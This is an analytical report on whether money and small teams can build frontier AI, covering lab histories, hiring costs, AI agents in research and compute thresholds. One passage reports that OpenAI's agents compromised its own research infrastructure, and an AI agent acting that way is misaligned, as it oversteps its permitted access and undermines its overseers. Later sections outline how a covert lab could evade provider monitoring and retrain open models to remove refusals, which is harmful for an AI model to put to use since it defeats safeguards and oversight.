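Musk started xAI in March 2023 with 11 co-founders from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. By the end of 2024 it had raised about $12 billion and built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 23 months after the company started, and immediately ranked first on Chatbot Arena. xAI is the strongest case for the view that money can buy what an experienced organization has. But its founders already knew how to train large models, so the money mostly added chips.

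xAI's standing against its rivals has risen and fallen since Musk merged the company into SpaceX in February 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its composite index, two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5 (*Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). Grok 4.7 followed in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, Google came sixth, and no Grok model made the top six.

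The next model, Grok 4.8, was still in training in November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the company had replaced its software for reinforcement learning and for running models, and that Musk gave this as one reason for the delay.

SpaceX bought the coding start-up Cursor for $60 billion in August. Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) summarizes a New York Times story reporting that by November he was telling employees that renting out the chips made more money than using them for Grok. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power, and Google pays about $800 million.

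Those chips are apparently worth more to Anthropic than to their owner, SpaceX. This suggests that SpaceX bought hardware faster than it learned to use it. But Anthropic also has far more paying customers, so it might outbid Grok's developers even if both companies were equally good at training models.

### Meta rebuilt a team it already had

Meta had plenty of chips and years of experience with its Llama models when Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Many found it weaker than they expected from its published scores, and Meta released a different version from the one that had done well on Chatbot Arena. Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model.

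Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending heavily on a new AI team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August Meta had hired about 50 people from rivals, more than 20 of them from OpenAI, according to press reports. In October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division but spared the new core team.

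That team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. By October, the team's Muse Wonder Full had the best score on one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index, though Meta had no model in the top six overall. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that only three companies, including Meta, had a model that no other company could beat at the same price or less.

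Meta therefore partly caught up within about ten months of starting to hire. A new company could hardly have done so that fast, because Meta already had clusters, data and hundreds of engineers when its recruits arrived.

### Famous founders, few models

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company has raised about $3 billion and had around 20 employees in early 2025. As of October 2026, it had released no models, papers or products, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Sutskever has said he does not want to sell products along the way, so the lack of releases is weak evidence of failure. The company could have strong results it hasn't shown anyone.

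Thinking Machines, the start-up behind the Tinker training service, has revealed more. Mira Murati launched it in February 2025 with about 30 people, and it soon raised $2 billion. Its first model took 17 months. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The 6ND rule gives the compute:

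C ≈ 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Yet Inkling scored only 25 on the older version of Artificial Analysis's index in October, according to FutureSearch, when the top five models scored 54 to 58. Inkling's developer wrote that it was not the strongest model available and presented it as a base for customers to adapt.

The second generation was much better. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31 on the newer index in November, up from 13 for Inkling Small. The best downloadable Chinese models had scored 32 a few days earlier. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the gain to improvements at every step, including more efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The model solved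 25% of the tasks on a private coding test, while Meta's open-weight Muse Spark solved 8%.

Such a jump in under four months suggests that a new team learns a lot from its first complete model. But two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on the same index, twice Inkling 2 Small's score. The latest release from Inkling's developer, Inkling 2 Mini, is a model for laptops that scored 20.

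FutureSearch lists other well-funded start-ups that had not released a public model by October 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, had raised $1.1 billion. AMI Labs, the new company of Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, had raised $1.03 billion. Both are young, and neither is trying to build a conventional language model.

### Microsoft started late

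In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large models, and paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Microsoft AI, the new division they joined, released its first large language model in August 2025. The model ranked 13th on Chatbot Arena.

Microsoft AI's 2026 reasoning model is more impressive. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with 35 billion active parameters, trained on about 34 trillion tokens using 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Training took 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70% of what V4-Pro took. The team used no text generated by other developers' models, which makes the result harder to achieve and better evidence of the team's own skill. The team describes the model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model in early 2026, and doesn't claim to lead.

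Microsoft's slow start doesn't prove that money can't buy experience. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI limited the size of the models it could train on its own, and it could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime.

| Company | Money | People | Time to a first competitive model | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | about $12 billion by the end of 2024 | 12 founders; over 1,000 staff by 2025, many of them data annotators | 23 months (Grok 3) | two points behind the leader in August; outside the top six in October |
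| Meta's new division | $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, plus pay and chips | about 50 recruits from rivals, plus existing staff | about 10 months (Muse Spark) | first on one of nine tests; outside the top six overall |
| Safe Superintelligence | about $3 billion | about 20 in early 2025 | none after more than two years | no public model |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion in its first round | about 30 at launch | 21 months (Inkling 2 Small, among open-weight models) | 31 points, against about 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
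| Microsoft AI | $650 million to Inflection; the rest not published | about 70 from Inflection at the start | about two years (MAI-Thinking-1, among models of its size) | level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, by its own account |

"Competitive" means different things in different rows, so the times are only roughly comparable. The two companies that came closest to the leaders also had the most chips. But Thinking Machines used more compute on Inkling than DeepSeek used on V4-Pro and got a weaker model, so compute can't explain all the differences.

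### Choosing which experiments to trust

Since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, a lab needs a way to tell which results to believe. The *MAI-Thinking-1* report gives an unusually clear account of how one company does this. Its researchers train a "ladder" of models, with 0.4 billion to 36 billion active parameters, and judge a proposed change by its effect across several sizes. They start by fitting a scaling law to the existing design:

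L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the model's prediction error, C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α are constants. They then ask how much compute the old design would need to reach the new design's error, and divide that by what the new design used:

efficiency gain = (A / (L_new − E))^(1/α) / C_new

A result of 1.10 means that the old design would need 10% more compute to match the new one. Small measurement errors can change this result a lot. If α were 0.15, a design that lowered the removable part of the model's error by 2% would have an efficiency gain of 1.14. If luck lowered it by 1% in a single training run, the design would appear to have a gain of 1.07.

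The best design can also depend on how a team measures efficiency. Microsoft AI considered putting sub-networks in every layer of the model instead of every second layer. One version was 3% more efficient measured by FLOP. But the team kept the existing design because it used the chips better and needed only 82% as much time to reach the same error. The team also found that the results of experiments on balancing the sub-networks could change depending on whether the software discarded tokens when a sub-network was full, even if it discarded very few.

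Anyone can now copy this procedure, but the habit of applying it to every idea, including one that a senior colleague likes, is harder to copy. A new company also has no record of which of its past small experiments gave misleading results.

### Why extra people can make a model worse

A company may have 20 teams looking for improvements, but it usually combines their work into one model. Lambert argues in Interconnects that hiring can't ease this bottleneck, because the few people who decide on the architecture and data need to understand how all the changes affect one another.

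Extra staff can do harm because they want their work to count. Teams push their way into the company's most important project, and managers keep people happy by including work that makes the model worse. Senior directors may delay a release until it shows results for their own departments. A large organization can therefore produce plenty of good research and still fail to combine it in one model.

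Larger teams also share information more slowly. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Lambert recommends keeping a small team in one room, sharing knowledge widely, and separating teams only where their work doesn't interact. Long-term research should have its own staff, because the people making the next model will always have more urgent work.

Failed runs also test an organization. Lambert advises managers to expect them and not to overreact. He also warns against leaders imposing technical choices that experiments don't support, although these choices sometimes succeed because so many techniques work. Researchers call a large run with many untested changes a "yolo run", and Arcee's six simultaneous fixes to Trinity Large came close to one. A rich company can afford to try again after a failure, but that helps only if its managers keep the team together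 and let it find out what went wrong.

Nobody has tested Lambert's account systematically. Meta's troubles with Llama 4 fit it well, but Lambert had Meta in mind, so they don't independently confirm it. Adding people also doesn't always hurt. On Tülu 3, more people could often have sped up the exploration of new methods, and the project was short of staff willing to keep working on data.

### What know-how costs

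Hiring is the main way to buy tacit knowledge, and in 2025 a few people were offered as much as star athletes earn. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta executives replied that only a few senior people got offers near that size. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher.

Ordinary experienced staff cost far less but are still expensive. Anthropic's personnel spending in the first half of 2026, annualized and divided by its September headcount, was about $1.2 million per employee, including shares. The true average was higher because the company had fewer employees earlier in the year.

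A high salary doesn't guarantee that people stay. At least two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within about a month. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January, but it still released Inkling six months later. xAI reached 61 points with Grok 4.6 in August 2026, although all of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left by the end of March. So one or two people rarely know the whole training recipe, because much of it is in the code, the test results and the memories of the remaining staff.

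The number of people needed depends on the task. Eighteen core contributors made R1 from an existing base model, and 13 people at Arcee worked on Trinity Large every day with help from two suppliers. A well-documented design would probably need 10 to 20 experienced people who between them know data, architecture, chip software and reinforcement learning, though this is a guess. They would do better if some had already worked together. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group after working on models such as GPT-3, and released Claude about two years later.

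At $1.2 million each, 15 such people would cost $18 million a year, slightly more than the estimated rent for V4-Pro's pretraining. A team of 150 researchers and engineers, the size of DeepSeek's in 2024, would cost $180 million a year. Anthropic spends little on staff compared with compute, but a follower that paid Anthropic's wages could easily spend more on people than on its final run.

### What a buyer outside the law could still get

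Liang Wenfeng paid for DeepSeek's early years through his hedge fund, so one person's money can support a serious lab. But Liang could recruit openly and his researchers could put their names on papers, which probably wouldn't be possible for a billionaire defying a government ban on frontier training.

Cash would still buy a lot. The billionaire could download open-weight models, rent chips through a company with a plausible business, and pay contractors who didn't know what their work was for. Trade-secret law would also be less of a barrier to a buyer who was already breaking the law and might pay for confidential files. Lawful employers have to worry about cases like the one xAI brought in August 2025, which accused a former engineer of taking such files before a planned move to OpenAI.

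Shares would lose most of their appeal, because an illegal lab could hardly go public or sell itself to a larger company. The buyer would have to replace them with cash and add a premium for the risk of prison. If each person wanted five times Anthropic's average pay, 15 people would cost $90 million a year and 150 would cost $900 million. Some billionaires could afford even the larger sum.

Many of the best candidates would refuse at any price. They already earn well, and they would be giving up publication, a career they could talk about, and a contract that a court would enforce. Those who accepted would tend to have fewer alternatives or a strong belief in the project. But a ban might enlarge this group by putting experienced researchers out of work.

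Buying a company is the quickest legal way to get a team with established habits, as Microsoft did in effect with Inflection. A buyer operating illegally could acquire a lawful start-up that adapts open models, but would then have to tell its engineers what they were building or keep them from finding out. The secret would be easier to keep if each person knew only a small part of the project, but Lambert advises letting everyone on a small team see what the others are learning. Fifteen trusted people in one room could share what they learn and still keep the project secret, but a group as large as the one that made DeepSeek-V3 could not.

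## Can AI agents stand in for the missing staff?

AI agents can already do much of the routine work of training a model, such as writing code, watching a run overnight and tracing ordinary bugs. They do very little of the planning, and they have not yet made major advances in training on their own. By a rough estimate, the best agents could now let a team of 50 to 75 people do work that once needed 100. But those agents run on the computers of the companies that governments would watch most closely under a restriction. A team that avoided these companies would have to use weaker, downloadable models.

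### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides research work into six phases, following a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the ideas, building code and datasets, running the training, analyzing the results and communicating them. Agents were doing more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, when they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing noticeably more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

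OpenAI said in the same report that it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged the ideas and decided which ones to scale up.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. Success rates varied even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when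 writing code that runs finished models.

These estimates come from everyday work, in which researchers choose what to give an agent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have started assigning different tasks, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

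Counting only unaided successes also understates how useful agents are, because a researcher who steps in for ten minutes during a four-to-eight-hour task still saves most of that time. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of that length involved at least one human intervention.

### Anthropic speeds up, Google reports no change

Faster work on individual tasks doesn't necessarily produce better models sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt so far to test this. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

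According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's scores on a composite index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

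METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

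Outsiders can't check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The assessment is also only indirect evidence about small teams. Anthropic was hiring quickly throughout this period, and METR did not test whether fewer people could do the same work with agents.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

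The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if agents save engineers many hours but the whole project still has to wait for chips or decisions. Google may also have sped up since October.

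There is less evidence from outside the big labs. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks at public records for optimizing AI training, including one from nanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. AI had contributed to some of the records, but by August the pace of improvement had not clearly changed. METR found this puzzling, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple model could advance the best known results on five optimization problems at trivial cost.

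METR (2026) had also tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers outside the labs, by comparing tasks done with and without it. This was difficult because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### Which of the missing jobs agents can do

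| Job | Evidence | How well agents cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a training run | 79% unaided success at OpenAI | mostly |
| Solving everyday technical problems | fewer OpenAI researchers ask colleagues for help | mostly |
| Writing research code and preparing data | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | partly |
| Writing code to run models efficiently | 25% unaided success | a little |
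| Finding better training methods | no highly significant unaided contributions at Anthropic | a little |
| Choosing the recipe and deciding when to scale up | planning is a minimal share of agents' output | hardly at all |
| Hiring, raising money and obtaining chips | none | hardly at all |

Agents probably help a small team most with infrastructure. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its office hours. A start-up has no such team to ask, so an agent that can help with failing experiments is more useful to it than to OpenAI.

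With a 79% success rate, agents still need an engineer on call. An agent can notice that the model's error is rising and wake the engineer, but finding the cause is much harder when nobody has described the fault before, as happened to DeepSeek with V4. A wrong guess can also waste days on thousands of chips, whereas a mistake in ordinary code usually does little harm.

AI agents' weakness at writing code for running models matters even to a team with no customers. Reinforcement learning requires the model to make huge numbers of attempts, so slow code makes post-training more expensive. A team with an unusual model design would still need a specialist to write that code.

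### How many people would remain

Suppose a team needs N people without agents and can delegate a share d of its working hours. Agents finish a share s of the delegated work on their own, and people do the rest themselves. Assigning and checking the work takes people a share c of the time they would have needed to do it. The team then needs:

people = N × [1 − d × (s − c)]

Suppose a team of 100 can delegate 70% of its hours to agents, and checking the agents' work takes 10% of the time the team would have spent doing it. Both percentages are guesses. If agents succeed at 46% of the delegated work, as they did on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the team needs 100 × [1 − 0.7 × (0.46 − 0.10)], or about 75 people. If agents were as good at everything as they are at monitoring training runs, the team would need 52.

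OpenAI's researchers gave an answer inside this range. Asked hypothetically in a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, leaving 60 people out of 100. The researchers may have been thinking more about their own convenience than the team's results, and nobody has tested the trade in practice.

Even if agents were perfect and needed no checking, the team would still need 30 people, because it can't delegate 30% of its hours. The discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR gives a similar example. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and coding is useless without that work, then instant coding can at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the essay's assumptions. Researchers can also probably substitute some kinds of work for others, for example by running more experiments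 instead of thinking longer about each one.

The minimum team size will fall if agents learn to plan research and judge results. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off as agents do more of the research.

Very small teams can't cut staff in the same proportion. By an earlier guess, a team of 10 to 20 experienced people could repeat a well-documented design, and removing 40% of them would leave 6 to 12. Those who remain must still know enough between them about data, architecture, chip software and reinforcement learning to recognize when an agent is wrong. The last few people have to be experts, so they are much harder to replace than the first few.

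### Agents are not cheap

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That is $600,000 a year over 250 working days. If 60 people with agents replaced a team of 100, the agents would cost $36 million a year. The other 40 people would have cost $10 million a year at $250,000 each, or $48 million at Anthropic's average of about $1.2 million. Agents would save money only for a team that paid wages close to Anthropic's.

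Even that saving may be an illusion, because the median hides some very heavy users. A tenth of OpenAI's researchers used at least $23,000 a day. If the next 40% used at least the median amount, the average was no lower than:

0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260

At that rate, agents for 60 people would cost about $49 million. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and a team could reduce the bill by using agents less. A covert team might also accept the full price, since raising money is easier than recruiting 40 experts who are willing to break the law.

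### Why the largest labs may gain more

Small teams can buy some of the AI help that leading labs use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the research skills of publicly available models. But CSET points out that labs often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so customers often work with older agents than the labs do.

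The labs can also afford to run many more agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If agents speed up research in proportion to how many a company can run, they will help a company with billions of dollars of chips more than they will help a start-up.

Experiments also need chips. About half of the training innovations in Barnett's study took roughly 10²¹ FLOP or less to test, which is about 700 GPU-hours, or $1,400 of rented time. If a team's agents proposed 1,000 such experiments a month, running them all would cost $1.4 million a month and occupy about 950 chips around the clock, before any tests at a larger scale. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Its researchers each ran more experiments in 2026, but the company's compute supply had also grown.

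### What providers can refuse or see

Companies limit access to their strongest models partly by keeping them in-house. They can also offer some abilities only to approved customers and close the accounts of users who break the rules. Google's October report covers account enforcement after launch and a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program. OpenAI also restricts its own researchers. In August it found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required staff to run the model only in more secure research environments.

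Governments could add rules of their own. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on frontier research, including monitoring what people use AI models for and allowing chips to run only approved models. Scher also argues that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring researchers.

Determined customers can get around account checks for a time. The three Chinese companies used Claude through thousands of false accounts before Anthropic identified them. A research agent would reveal far more to a provider than ordinary questions would, because it reads the team's code, error logs and experimental results. A covert team could divide the work among many accounts and disguise it as something harmless, but an agent is less useful when it can't see the whole problem.

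### What downloadable models allow

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. The team can run it on its own chips and retrain it if it refuses some requests, and no provider sees the work. A small team can afford the hardware. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters fill the memory of 20 H100s. Three servers with a total of 24 H100s would cost about $35,000 a month to rent and could run several agents at once.

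This privacy comes with a weaker agent, because open-weight models trail the leaders by some months. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If a downloaded model did research as well as OpenAI's agents did seven months earlier, it would finish 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Under the same assumptions as before, a team of 100 would still need 91 people, compared with 75 for a team using the October agents. The true difference could be larger, because open-weight models have been especially weak at long agentic tasks. But a team that waited seven months might be able to download something as good as October's agents.

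Scher proposes preventing the spread of models that can do AI research. This would have to happen before the models are released, because copying them is trivial and Scher considers them much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### Fewer people who know

Agents let a covert team recruit fewer experts, which lowers the chance of a leak because fewer people could report the project. Agents also don't change employers or discuss their work with friends. But the team has to choose between strong agents whose provider might discover the project and weaker ones that leave more work for people.

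Agents can also expose a project by accident. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI has monitoring systems and safety staff to deal with such incidents, but a covert team that had replaced most of its engineers with agents would have few people to notice them. An agent that broke into someone else's computers could also lead investigators to the team.

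## Does it matter if small teams stay behind, once a dangerous level is cheap to reach?

Staying behind makes a small team less dangerous in some ways but not in others. Small teams have so far trailed the leading developers, so defenders could use stronger models than theirs. But some levels of ability would be dangerous however far ahead the leaders were, and any such level gets cheaper to reach every year. If recent rates continue, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will, in roughly two to four years, take no more compute than Arcee's Trinity Large did.

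### Why the same progress helps leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine what happens as each dollar spent on training buys a better model. They describe a model's performance p like this:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on compute. The function f_h turns dollars into FLOP and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a turns FLOP into performance and improves as researchers find better methods.

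These improvements have an "access effect", which lowers the price of a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which raises the level that a given budget can buy. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 four years later, a drop of nearly fourfold a year.

Suppose a large company, a smaller one and an individual each keep their own annual spending constant, and a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first, the smaller one later and the individual last. By then the large company is well past it, but the individual can now do whatever makes the ability dangerous.

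In practice, leaders also increase their spending and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. The lead shrinks when performance on a task has little room left to improve. For example, software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. Leaders can also give up their lead by releasing a model's parameters.

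### How fast the cost falls

The cost of reaching a fixed level after t years is:

cost after t years = today's cost / (a × h)^t

Each year, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level by a factor of a, the efficiency gain, and the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of h, the hardware gain. The two gains multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out, because a team that needs a third as many FLOP also pays less for each FLOP.

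A recent estimate of the efficiency gain comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of capability and related it to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, comparing models of different sizes within each generation because Meta had trained them with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means efficiency improved each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

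This figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1 (no gain) to 50, mainly because the three generations give different values of k. The estimated gain is four- or fivefold from the first two and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. When Ho and colleagues used the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones, they got a gain of about ninefold. They left out distilled models, so a follower that can train on a stronger model's outputs might need even less compute.

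Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a threefold gain per year, but also cites a tenfold gain every two to five years in areas such as language and image recognition, which is 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold for methods and 1.3-fold for hardware.

### From 10²⁶ FLOP to a run the size of Trinity's

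A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 75 times as large as the one that produced Trinity Large. At a sixfold gain per year, better methods would close that gap in:

t = ln 75 / ln 6 ≈ 2.4 years

At threefold, it would take 3.9 years. Cheaper chips bring the price down sooner, though they don't reduce the FLOP needed. The last column of the table shows when training today's 10²⁶ FLOP model would cost as much as a run of Trinity's size costs now.

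| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the compute falls 75-fold | Years until the cost falls 75-fold, with h = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Many small teams could pay more than this calculation assumes. If each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour and rents for $2, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. A backer with $20 million for the final run would need the price to fall only sevenfold. That would take 11 months at a sixfold efficiency gain and 17 months at threefold.

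These dates assume the team has the best recipe available at the time. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have stopped publishing even basic details of their models, so methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, information leaks, or someone else makes the same discovery. If a recipe takes a year to spread, the team must wait a year longer. But a small team can also find better methods itself, as Magic did when it matched DeepSeek V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute.

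### If the gains slow down

Nobody knows whether methods will keep improving this fast. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold in the first year, but each later year brings only half as much progress as the year before, measured on a logarithmic scale. The yearly gains would be 6, then 2.4, then 1.6, and their product would never exceed 36. Better methods alone would then never bring a run of 10²⁶ FLOP down to Trinity's size. But with chips also getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, the cost of the run would still fall 75-fold within four years.

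Someone with a small budget also might not get the full gain, since MIT measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable methods help large training runs more than small ones. Ho and colleagues assume the gain is the same at every scale and say they don't have enough data to check.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how scale-dependent methods could inflate a company's estimate of its efficiency gains. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be a little over threefold. But if the company tried the new methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of only 2.5-fold. At 2.5-fold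 a year, the 75-fold reduction would take 4.7 years instead of 3.9.

The difference could be larger for a small team, because it would be using methods developed for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at around a hundredth of that scale. Magic's result suggests that small runs can gain a lot too, but it covers only pretraining. The sixfold estimate is plausibly somewhat too fast for small teams.

### Most Claude models fall below the usual limit

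Lawmakers have often used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government dropped in 2025, set one at 10²⁶ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

The higher line now looks badly placed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set benchmark records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. By the arithmetic above, renting chips for any of those training runs would have cost less than $139 million. A wealthy individual could pay that today but would not have Anthropic's recipe.

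Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower limit to cover more Claude models and thinks that would be reasonable.

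The disclosure covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods found since then would let a developer match it with about 10²⁶.

Even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would place Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling (1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining), just above the stronger DeepSeek V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴), which would fall just below the threshold. This is partly because models with equally good pretraining can differ a lot in capability after reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers toward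 more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

A compute limit meant to stop a fixed capability would also have to keep falling. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The last figure is slightly less than the compute volunteers used to train Covenant-72B on pooled machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends that inspectors either watch a large share of the world's compute from the start or widen their monitoring over time.

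*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer testing, and updating the limit as technology changes. This approach suits companies that cooperate with regulators, but a covert team would not submit its model for testing, so authorities would still have to find its chips.

### About four months behind

A team doesn't have to train a dangerous model if it can download one. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months:

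lag = 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

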